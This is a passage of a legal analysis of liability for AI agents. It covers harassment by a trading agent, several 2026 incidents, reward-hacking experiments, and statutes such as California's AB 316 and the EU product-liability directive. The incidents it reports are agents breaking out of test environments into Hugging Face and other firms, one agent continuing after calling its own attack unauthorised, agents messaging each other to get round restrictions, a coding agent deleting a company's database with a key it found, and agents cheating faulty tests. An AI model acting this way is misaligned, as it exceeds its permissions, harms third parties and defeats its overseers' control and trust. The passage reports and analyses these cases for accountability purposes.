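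The last, practical objection came from critics of the British investigation, who said money should go first to the record backlog of physical rape cases. This is a reason for police to be selective about which cases they pursue, but it doesn't bear on whether the conduct should be legal.

### Thirty messages from Ana's agent

Suppose Ana's agent, still under instructions to make a profit, offers to buy a rare cloak from a player called Mia, who refuses. On Saturday night it sends her thirty messages. Some are sexual, and others threaten to find out where she lives. Ana is away for the weekend and reads none of them. English law applies.

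Harassment is easier to prove against Ana than theft in one respect, because she need not have known that the messages were harassment if a reasonable person with the same information would have thought so. But on Saturday she knew only that a trading program was running, and she had never heard of Mia. The answer would change if the agent had threatened another player the week before and Ana had seen the complaint. McGlynn and Rigotti (2024) worry in *Meta-Rape* that defendants will say they did not realise that harassing an avatar was serious. That excuse would not help Ana much, since written threats to find someone's home are alarming in any medium.

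The thirty messages look like a course of conduct, but the offence requires that the conduct be Ana's. If she had written thirty emails and scheduled them for Saturday night, each would plainly be her act. Here her only act was to start the agent, and she did not choose to contact Mia. If the agent had instead sent one message to each of thirty players, no player would have received the two that the offence normally requires. The Act has a separate rule for harassing several people to pressure someone, but it requires an intention to apply that pressure, which Ana did not have.

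On Monday morning Mia sends Ana the messages. Ana reads them but leaves the agent running because it is making money, and by the evening it has sent five more. English criminal law rarely punishes people for doing nothing, but it makes an exception for those who have created a danger. In *R v Miller* (1983), a man fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress burning and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had started the fire and did nothing about it once he knew. No court has to extend that reasoning to software, but it fits Ana's case well, since she started the agent and could stop it with a click.

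The prosecution would do best to rely on the five later messages, because Ana knew by then what the agent was doing and two messages are enough for a course of conduct. If one of them threatened rape or serious injury, that message alone might support a charge under the Online Safety Act, provided the court accepted that Ana had sent it. But she would need a fair chance to act. If she read Mia's complaint at nine o'clock and switched the agent off at five past, she should not be convicted over two messages it sent in between.

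The 1997 Act also lets Mia sue for damages, including for anxiety, and ask for an injunction without waiting for the police. Breaking the injunction without a reasonable excuse is a crime, and Ana could no longer say that she didn't know. An employer can be vicariously liable for harassment by an employee, as the House of Lords held in *Majrowski v Guy's and St Thomas's NHS Trust* (2006), but in the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view this liability would not extend to harassment by an AI agent.

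McGlynn and Rigotti briefly consider AI-generated avatars that abuse other avatars, and say that holding their creators responsible will be necessary but "likely complicated". It is complicated partly because "creator" could mean Ana or the developer. Ana learns from Mia's complaint about the one agent she controls. The developer, which may have a million customers, learns much less from one complaint. After fifty similar complaints, it would know that its product threatens people who refuse to sell.

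### An avatar with nobody behind it

Now suppose that an AI agent, not Mia, runs the avatar, and no person reads its messages. Sexual assault requires another person, and the victim of harassment must be an individual, so neither offence is possible, even if Ana types every message herself. McGlynn and Rigotti note that their definition of meta-rape could include abuse of AI-run avatars, but they limit their argument to human users. Their main reasons for punishing the conduct, sexual autonomy and recognition for victims, both require a victim.

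The sender's belief can still matter. English law punishes some attempts that could never have succeeded, which is why police officers can pose as children online to catch adults who send them sexual messages. An adult who sends such messages to an AI-run avatar, believing it to be a child, could also be guilty of an attempt. The law of attempts does not cover the basic harassment offence, which is too minor, but it does cover the more serious offence of putting someone in fear of violence. The Communications Act offence does not depend on the recipient. The House of Lords held in *DPP v Collins* (2006) that it is complete once the sender transmits the message, so in principle it could apply to a menacing message that only software received.

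If Ana's agent sends the messages to another agent and no person knows about it, there is no victim and no guilty mind, and it is hard to see what a prosecution would be for. But other players may see the exchange, and they cannot always tell which avatars are controlled by people. An operator can address this by banning abusive messages regardless of who receives them, without having to find out who, if anyone, was hurt.

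The AI-run avatar may also look like a real person. If someone builds a copy of Mia and uses it for sex, she is not present and receives no message. McGlynn and Rigotti compare this to a sexual deepfake and argue that it violates her autonomy in much the same way. The 2025 offence would apply only if the copy looked like a photograph or film of her, so a recognisable cartoon version would probably be legal.

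## Incidents and experiments with deployed AI agents

In 2026, AI agents used other people's credentials, took data, deleted a company's database and sent the police a false tip, mostly without anyone asking them to. Most of the evidence comes from the companies that built the agents. These companies have the logs, so their reports are the best record of what happened, but they also choose what to publish. None of these reports is a finding of legal fault.

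### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure how well they could hack. It had not given them internet access, but they could install software through an internal server that was connected to the internet.

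OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a timeline of the incident. On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note on the server asking other agents for a missing file. Two weeks later an agent used the server to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed forbidden internet access and some of the messages in late May. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the server. The security team rebuilt it and let testing resume, but the people leading that response did not know agents had been using it to communicate. By 8 July the agents were online again, and over the next few days they ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

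The agents were looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during the break-in were among those 198. Most of the agents already had the right answer. They had read online that the test also checked how an agent found the answer, but OpenAI's version did not, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

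It is easier to say who acted in the Hugging Face incident than when Ana's agent logged in as another player, because OpenAI built the agents, set them to work and ran them on its own systems. Perplexity defeated Amazon's injunction because its customers' browsers made the connection, but no customer stood between OpenAI and Hugging Face. Intent would be the obstacle to a CFAA claim, since there is no sign in OpenAI's account that an employee meant the agents to enter Hugging Face.

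One agent wrote that its attack was "arguably unauthorized" and could be risky, then returned to its goal. If an employee had written that, a prosecutor would have strong evidence of a guilty mind. The agent's note shows that someone monitoring the agents' reasoning could have seen the problem, but it does not prove what anyone at OpenAI knew.

The discovery in late May would matter more in a negligence claim, because it gave OpenAI evidence six weeks before the break-in that its agents could get around their restrictions. Testing may have resumed because one team did not tell another, but that is a poor excuse, since a careful company makes sure such warnings reach the people who decide whether to continue.

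Hugging Face lost control of some private data and had to contain and investigate the attack. In updates to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had used four accounts on four other services. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its programme for cyber defenders, but the statement mentions no payment. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for details of the attack and $100 million worth of computing power to build defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. He asked at a meeting, not in a lawsuit. Fortune (2026) reported that on 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis.

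### A simulation that was connected to the internet

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which its Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside company whose test environment it was using.

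The three models involved behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website had the same name as the fictional target. It took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs its written reasoning eventually recognised that the company was real, but it continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real computers ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to get further into that company's systems. Its reasoning had noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, but concluded that it was still in a simulation.
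- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a flaw in the models, partly because it had given the models false information. That is a fair defence of the models, but not much of one for Anthropic. If a film company hands an actor a gun and tells him it holds blanks, without checking, the actor's innocent belief doesn't help the company.

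The false information is only part of the explanation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in a separate test, even though the testers had deliberately given it internet access. Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents running on OpenAI's models did so too.

The earliest of Anthropic's three incidents dated from April, but the company did not find them until late July. It wrote to the victims on 27 July, and the two it reached had not noticed the break-ins. By contrast, Hugging Face had caught its intruders within days. A victim who does not know about a break-in cannot change its passwords or make a claim, so a developer that keeps logs without reading them can make the harm worse.

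The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts and that all four cases arose in tests built by the same outside partner. A court dividing responsibility would have to look at both companies, because Anthropic wrote the instructions and the partner built the environment. Anthropic accepts that both companies could have checked the records more thoroughly.

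### A false tip and a deleted database

Much smaller harms can still take a long time to discover. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October, covers actions that Claude took on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam, but called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*. Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

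The false tip could have wasted a detective's week or directed suspicion at an innocent person, but it probably caused too little loss for a damages claim. It involved no theft or intrusion. A person who knowingly sends a false tip may commit a crime, but no person knew about this one.

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. According to its founder, Jer Crane, the agent was Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, and it deleted the live data and the backups in nine seconds. It had run into a login problem during a routine task, found an access key in an unrelated file and used the key to delete storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. Crane had not realised that the key allowed deletion, and Railway's system did not require confirmation of the command. Railway later recovered the data.

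This agent was working for a customer, unlike OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, so responsibility is harder to assign. PocketOS left a powerful key where the agent could find it, and Railway accepted an irreversible command without a check. Cursor's maker built the product, and Anthropic trained the model inside it. Each of the four could have prevented the loss with little effort, and their contracts probably largely determine who would pay for it. The rental firms that depended on the data had no say in these decisions.

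### The hijacked tool at Binance

Hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*. Futurism reported that Binance's own investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of a Binance AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argued that the hijacking was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

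In this case, whoever hijacked the tool had a guilty mind and is responsible for what they made it do. But a victim is unlikely to recover money from North Korean hackers, so any practical claim would be against a company that failed to stop them. On the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view of misuse by outsiders, such a claim would probably fail unless the tool was obviously dangerous. That would depend on which systems the tool could reach, whether it could act on them without a person's approval, and whether Binance had reason to expect someone to hijack it.

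### Cheating by example

The agents at OpenAI passed methods and goals to one another. One agent paused because it recognised that it should not harm real systems, and another told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. Researchers can use an experiment, but not an incident report, to measure how much the agents' behaviour depended on such messages.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing the designs and predictions in advance. The agents had to solve programming problems that each included one faulty test, which correct code always failed. The instructions told them not to write code aimed at passing that test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task honestly. Writing such code anyway is a form of reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how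 its work is graded.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read a shared file of their teammates' work, which labelled each submission as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In one experiment, a third of the agents cheated before the file contained any example to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions stating that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. When he removed the sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty file cheated.

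Catching cheats did not fully stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the file also cheated. A warning from an honest agent worked much better if it came before the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% when the file marked the cheat as accepted.

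In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But all 3,055 of these agents followed the rule when they moved to a second problem. Cheating persisted in another experiment, where agents stayed in the same conversation. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so those experiments do not show how often a cheat would appear in ordinary use. All the tasks were programming problems, and four-fifths of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model. Models also behaved very differently. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

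A marketplace's sales history works somewhat like Vaid's shared file. If it shows a completed sale in which someone sold a common cloak as rare, other agents might copy it. The experiments do not prove that they would, but they give a company with a hundred trading agents a reason to test the agents together, since a test of one agent alone could miss the problem. They also give an operator a reason to remove a false listing from the history as well as refund the buyer, though Vaid did not test whether deleting a rejected cheat stops it from spreading.

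### Choosing a model

The safety-testing company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026 to compare how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The tracker gives the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives some of the models' results.

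| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives an example of what counts as cheating. An agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. In a real company, the other team would have lost its work. This is close to what happened at PocketOS.

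Differences this large could make the choice of model relevant to whether a firm took reasonable care. Suppose a trading firm picks a model that cheated in more than half of its test runs over an available one that cheated in fewer than one in a hundred. If its agent then cheats a customer, the firm should have to explain its choice. A lower price might justify using that model to sort photographs, but not to handle other people's money.

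A buyer should not read too much into the ranking, though. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them, which also makes it harder for others to judge how realistic they are. An agent that rarely cheats on these tasks might still give a false description of a cloak. The order can also change with the setting. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, whereas in his own experiments Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and every OpenAI model did. Gray Swan published the table in December, so a company cannot be blamed for failing to consult it in July.

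### What a careful company would have expected

Claude's false tip to the police about a murder would have been hard to predict. But as with the Law Commission's household robot, the general kind of harm is what matters. It was much easier to predict that an agent with internet access and a blocked task would try something on a website that the agent's developer had not intended.

Developers had evidence of this before the summer. METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month after its first report, accepts that containment was poor and that the models themselves had two flaws. They reasoned towards convenient conclusions and would do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had described both flaws in documents accompanying earlier models, so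 it would struggle to call such behaviour unforeseeable, even if it could not have foreseen the particular victims.

UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found cheating in all of its capability tests and warns that the same behaviour could cause harm in real use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 public user complaints about agents, of which 17.2% involved destructive actions. The site has not verified the complaints, and an AI model sorted them into categories. People rarely post about an agent that did its job, so the list can't be used to estimate how often things go wrong, but it does show that deleting someone's files is a familiar kind of accident.

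The easiest precaution a company can take is to tell its agent not to cheat. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested this with 22 models on cybersecurity tasks. The strictest instructions reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more than before. A careful company would therefore give this instruction but also take other precautions.

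Anthropic now asks outside companies that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to confirm before each test that the environment is sealed, check that the task is possible, state what the agent may and may not touch, and monitor the agent in real time so that they can stop it. None of these precautions required new science. American courts generally do not let a claimant use precautions a company adopted after an accident to prove that it was careless beforehand, so these would be of limited use in a claim against Anthropic over the July incidents. They would be more useful against a company that ignored the same precautions in 2027.

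A user like Ana knows much less than a developer. She may not know which model her agent runs on, and it would be unreasonable to expect her to read METR's reports. But she knows that she gave the agent her account and set no limits, and by December 2026 she could have read about misbehaving agents in an ordinary newspaper. She can also take simple precautions, such as setting a $50 limit so that even a model that cheats much more often can do little damage. With unlimited access, even a model that almost never cheats can empty her account.

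Developers can object that a court would be punishing them for honesty. Anthropic's victims learned about the break-ins only because Anthropic went looking, and a company that expects to pay for whatever it finds has a reason to look less carefully. That risk is real, but letting companies off whenever they confess would leave victims to bear the losses from tests they never agreed to take part in. It would be better to make the search less voluntary. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and, ideally, to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones. Those records would also help future victims, who now must rely mainly on what the developer chooses to publish. Stan (2026), in *AI agents are breaking into companies on their own*, writes that nobody can yet say who is liable when an agent breaks into a company, and without such records a court would struggle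 to establish even the facts.

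## Legal theories and new statutes on liability for AI agents

Lawyers have proposed treating an AI agent as its user's tool, an employee, a defective product, a dangerous activity or a legal person. The choice affects who pays when an agent does something nobody ordered. Legislators have mostly avoided choosing among these theories. California has abolished one defense, the European Union has extended product liability to software, and a bill before the US Senate would regulate consumer agents without settling who pays for their mistakes.

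### Why a program is not an agent in law

In law, an agent is someone who acts for another person, the principal, and can create rights and duties for them. If a company's buyer orders 500 chairs within her authority, the company has to pay for them. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, analyse AI systems through this relationship and point out that both sides have to agree to it. Ana can agree that software will trade for her, but the software cannot legally agree to anything. It also cannot owe her a human agent's duty of loyalty, or pay her damages if it acts against her interests.

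The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, requires both principal and agent to be persons. Its commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, even if the program malfunctions in a way nobody anticipated.

On this theory, whatever Ana's software does is her act. That works well for trades, because she should not be able to keep the profitable ones and disown the rest.

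But treating an AI agent as a tool can bind its user to purchases that agency law would not. If Ana tells a human assistant to spend no more than £50 and he spends £5,000, the seller can hold her to the purchase only if she had made it look as though he had the authority to make it. A tool has no authority to exceed, so Ana could be bound by anything her software buys unless courts borrow this limit from agency law.

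### Contracts between programs

American legislatures adopted the instrument theory for contracts long before people used language models to trade. Every state except New York has enacted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law on electronic commerce, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Act uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person reviewing each step, but the term does not make the program an agent under agency law.

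Section 14 contains three rules. The first two are in West Virginia Legislature's *Automated transaction*, and PocketLaw's *Automated transaction* reproduces all three:

1. Two programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the terms they reached.
2. A program and a person can also form a contract, for example when the person clicks a button, knowing that this will make the program complete the sale.
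3. The ordinary law that applies to the contract determines its terms.

Neither Ana nor the buyer can therefore escape a sale merely because Ana was asleep. But section 14 only removes the objection that no human took part. If the programs in *Quoine v B2C2* had traded ten Bitcoin for one Ether in West Virginia, the judge would still have had to decide whether a mistake made the contract void and whose knowledge mattered. The section also does not cover harm outside a contract, such as a break-in.

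The Act's drafters assumed that programs would follow preset instructions. But they acknowledged in their comments that software might one day act autonomously, and they left courts free to interpret "electronic agent" accordingly.

### The employee analogy

A company that replaces a clerk with software may escape liability it would have had for the clerk's mistakes. To prevent this, the law professor Mihailis Diamantis proposed in *Employed Algorithms* (2023) that courts treat some programs as a company's employees. A program would qualify if the company had substantial control over it and benefited substantially from it. The company would then be vicariously liable for harm the program caused, even if its managers had been careful.

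Gabison and Xian also use vicarious liability, but they assume that the principal has enough control over the agent for it to apply. American courts look at the contract and the degree of control, and employers are not normally liable for what independent contractors do. An AI agent that receives one vague instruction and works alone for two weeks looks more like an independent contractor than an employee.

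The main legal objection comes from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which argues that software cannot commit a wrong for which someone else could be liable. A court could avoid this objection by asking whether a human who did the same thing would have been negligent. That test works when an AI agent falsely describes a cloak, but it is harder to apply to a program that makes ten thousand trades a day, since no human could do that.

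It is also unclear who the employer would be. Ana chose the goal, but the developer determined how the software pursues goals and can change this with an update. The House of Lords faced a similar problem in *Mersey Docks v Coggins & Griffith* (1947), in which a harbour authority had hired out a crane with its driver. It held the authority liable for the driver's negligence, not the firm that had hired the crane, because the firm could tell him what to lift but not how to work the crane. By that reasoning, the developer would often be the employer, and would then be liable for the mistakes of every copy it had sold, including mistakes its customers had encouraged.

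### Careless choice and careless supervision

Negligence concerns only what people did, so a court can apply it without deciding what an agent is. Gabison and Xian describe two forms that American courts already apply in cases about human workers. Negligent selection means choosing a worker without reasonable checks, and negligent supervision means failing to monitor or control one. If Ana picks a notoriously dishonest trading agent, she may be liable for her choice. If her agent then hands part of the work to other agents, Gabison and Xian think negligent supervision fits better, because she did not choose them.

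However, supervising an AI agent is difficult. No user can write instructions for every situation, and Gabison and Xian note that models may deceive the people monitoring them or give answers designed to please. Constant checking also defeats the purpose of having an agent, since if Ana must read every listing before it goes up, she might as well write them herself. The law requires only reasonable care, so a spending limit and a weekly look at complaints might be enough for a small trader.

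Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, questions whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. Under negligence law, a player who lost his savings to an agent would recover nothing if its user and developer had both taken reasonable care. The same is true of many accidents that don't involve AI, but the objection is stronger for agents if such losses are common and the companies that profit from agents could easily insure against them.

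In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argues that scholars exaggerate how far AI disrupts tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract. He asks which rules would encourage developers and deployers to take worthwhile precautions without giving up useful products, and concludes that existing law should be refined rather than replaced. Critics say that when an AI system is unpredictable, it is impossible to prove what caused a loss. Herbosch compares this problem to medical malpractice, where a patient might have died even with proper treatment and courts have long had to judge how much difference the doctor's mistake made.

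The comparison helps, but a doctor's patient usually knows who treated him, while the victim of an agent may not know which model was running or even that he was dealing with software. Herbosch contrasts a driver who chooses a self-driving car with a hospital patient who does not know that doctors are using AI on him. Most people who trade with Ana's agent are more like the hospital patient, which is a reason to expect more care from Ana and the developer than if only Ana's money were at risk.

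### California's ban on blaming the AI

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, civil defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defence that the AI caused it autonomously. The statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, still allows them to raise any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and to show that another "person or entity" was at fault.

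This last part addresses an objection from the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology lobby group TechNet. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) summarises their fear that courts would exclude all evidence about an AI system's behaviour, even when it helped show what caused the harm. Senators amended the bill on 2 September 2025 to clarify which defences remain. The same analysis found no defendant who had succeeded by blaming an autonomous AI, and cited *Moffatt v. Air Canada* as an attempt to do so.

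AB 316 is less powerful than Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote it, suggested when she called it a "simple but powerful guardrail" in her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). A claimant still has to prove every part of a claim, and the statute does not make anyone liable for an agent's act. Ana could not defend herself in a Californian court by saying that her agent broke into an account by itself, but she could say that nobody in her position would have expected it to. A jury may find it hard to tell these two arguments apart.

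AB 316 may matter more when a jury divides fault. Without it, a defendant might ask the jury to assign 60% of the fault to the agent, which has no money, and hope to pay only the remaining 40%. The statute seems to rule this out because an agent is not a person and probably not an "entity".

### When the agent is a defective product

Gabison and Xian explain the economic argument for applying product liability to AI agents, which is that liability should fall on whoever can avoid the harm at the lowest cost. Users often cannot detect or correct a fault in a model, but the developer can. Developers answer that they cannot estimate the risk when they don't know how customers will use the product. They can address this in a contract with the customer, for example by charging more for risky uses, but an outsider such as the buyer of the cloak is not a party to that contract.

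American product liability law distinguishes manufacturing defects from design defects. A bottle that leaves the factory with a crack has a manufacturing defect, and the maker is liable however careful it was. If every bottle is too thin, the defect is in the design. Courts then often ask whether a safer design was available, which is close to asking whether the maker was negligent. Herbosch argues that inadequate training data should count as a manufacturing defect. Someone harmed by an agent trained on inadequate data would then not have to show how the developer should have designed it.

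This would help claimants, but the analogy is imperfect. A cracked bottle differs from the others on the line, whereas every copy of a badly trained model has the same fault. A court would also need a standard for adequate data, and might have to set it by comparing the developer's choices with the alternatives, as it does for a design defect.

Another difficulty, according to Gabison and Xian, is that software has features of both products and services. They think agents become more like services as they grow more autonomous, and courts normally judge services by negligence. The European Union has settled this point by legislation.

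### The revised European directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. It does not apply in England, where product liability probably does not cover pure software.

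Under the directive, software is a product whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Free, open-source software developed outside any business is exempt. A manufacturer that can still update its product remains in control of it after the sale, so the responsibility of the developer of Ana's agent would not end when she subscribed.

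A product is defective if it is not as safe as people are entitled to expect. The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. These powers would help a claimant when the developer holds the only logs.

Only natural persons can claim, so a trading firm could not. The European Parliament's summary lists the losses covered:

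- death and personal injury, including medically recognised harm to psychological health
- damage to property, or its destruction
- destruction or corruption of data that the victim does not use for professional purposes

The directive's preamble, which guides courts in interpreting the rules, adds that a purely economic loss is not enough by itself.

### Is lost game currency covered?

An AI agent that misspends a user's game currency usually does not destroy or corrupt data. If a defective agent spends $2,000 worth of Ana's currency on a worthless cloak, the operator's database records the payment correctly, and Ana's loss is purely economic. The same is true if the agent sends her currency to a thief.

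Ana could argue that the currency is property, as the English Court of Appeal held for RuneScape gold in a criminal case. A European court would not have to agree. Even if it did, the directive covers only property that a product damages or destroys, and moving currency to another account does not damage it.

She would have a better claim if the agent permanently deleted the currency or destroyed a rare sword, because the loss of a digital record looks much more like destruction of data. The operator might reply, though, that the data on its servers was never hers. If the operator restored the sword for free, she would have no material loss to claim for. The preamble mentions this possibility, with the example of a company that recreates data "in a virtual environment".

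Her trading could also defeat the claim, because the preamble excludes data used for professional purposes, even if the victim also uses it privately. This exclusion might apply to someone who trades for profit every day, but not to a player who only collects swords. The exclusion for property is narrower and covers only things used exclusively for work.

In the EU, national negligence or contract law may still cover financial losses. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims easier. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. People who lose game currency to an AI agent therefore depend on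 rules that differ between member states.

### Strict liability for running an agent

Some scholars would go further and make people pay for harm from AI regardless of fault or defect. Herbosch cites an article by Renee Henson, who would treat AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, a category that American courts have applied to blasting with explosives. A person who blasts rock must pay for a window the blast breaks, even if they did the work carefully.

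Hawthorne's worry about negligence supports this comparison, because courts ask whether an activity remains dangerous even when people take reasonable care. They also ask how common the activity is, and millions of people use AI to shop and write email, so it is hard to call that use abnormal. The rule also developed mainly for physical harm, whereas most losses in a virtual world are financial.

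Strict liability could also discourage developers from offering useful agents. Herbosch notes that some AI systems greatly benefit people who neither build nor use them. For example, an agent that detects fraudulent listings protects every buyer in the market. If its developer had to pay for all its mistakes but earned only a small part of its value, the developer might withdraw it. This is a reason to limit strict liability to particular uses, such as agents that can move other people's money, but it is a weak reason to exempt an agent that only enriches its owner.

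### Giving an avatar legal personality

The law already treats companies as legal persons, and Cheong (2024), in *The Rise of AI Avatars*, considers doing the same for avatars controlled by AI. Such an avatar could own virtual property, make contracts and be liable for its own acts. Supporters say that people dealing with the avatar would then know whom to sue, without having to trace an act back through the user and several companies.

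However, a judgment against an avatar is worth only as much as the avatar owns. If Ana's agent were a legal person with $30 in its account, the buyer of the $400 cloak could sue it and recover only $30. Ana could already have moved the profits to herself. Company owners can do the same, and courts sometimes respond by "piercing the veil", which means ignoring the company's separate existence and holding the people behind it liable. Cheong discusses this remedy for avatars. But a court that used it would still have to decide whether Ana or the developer was behind the agent, which is the question legal personality was supposed to avoid.

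Cheong also reports that critics object on principle, fearing that legal personality for software would weaken the basis of human rights or put machines' interests before people's. Lawmakers would have to decide how autonomous an avatar must be to qualify, although many avatars combine human and automated control. Cheong also considers distributed responsibility, under which several parties share liability for what an avatar does.

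Compulsory insurance could make legal personality for avatars workable, because an insurer would pay when the avatar could not. But a legislature could instead require users or developers to buy the same insurance, which would protect victims just as well without making avatars legal persons.

### The FTC and the AI AGENT Act

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, rejects the idea of an independent AI. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, quotes his remarks at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. Ferguson said that when a tool does what someone told it to do, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" He also said that "audit trails tell the real story". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, he meant that logs had shown supposedly uncontrollable systems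 following their instructions.

That describes an agent whose user told it to lie, but not every incident. Brinsa points out that the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database broke explicit safety rules, though it used only access that people had left available to it. Ferguson's remarks also have no legal force, but they show how he may use the FTC's existing powers over unfair and deceptive business practices. As a commissioner in 2024, he opposed penalising the company Rytr merely because customers could use its AI writing tool to produce fake reviews. Brinsa thinks Ferguson would hold a provider liable if it knew or had reason to know that a customer would use the product to break the law.

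The FTC may soon have a chance to test its powers. A senior official confirmed an industry-wide investigation of AI companies, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Zweifel-Keegan adds that the investigation reportedly covers incidents in which agents escaped their test environments. He also reports that the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee that hacking laws are poorly suited to such incidents because they require intentional access.

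Ferguson thinks it is too early for new laws, but Senator Mark Warner has proposed one. Warner published a draft of the AI AGENT Act in June 2026 and introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the bill would require the platforms it covers to admit authorised consumer agents "on the same terms as a user". The agents' providers would have to register with the FTC, keep auditable records, and meet duties of care and loyalty to the user.

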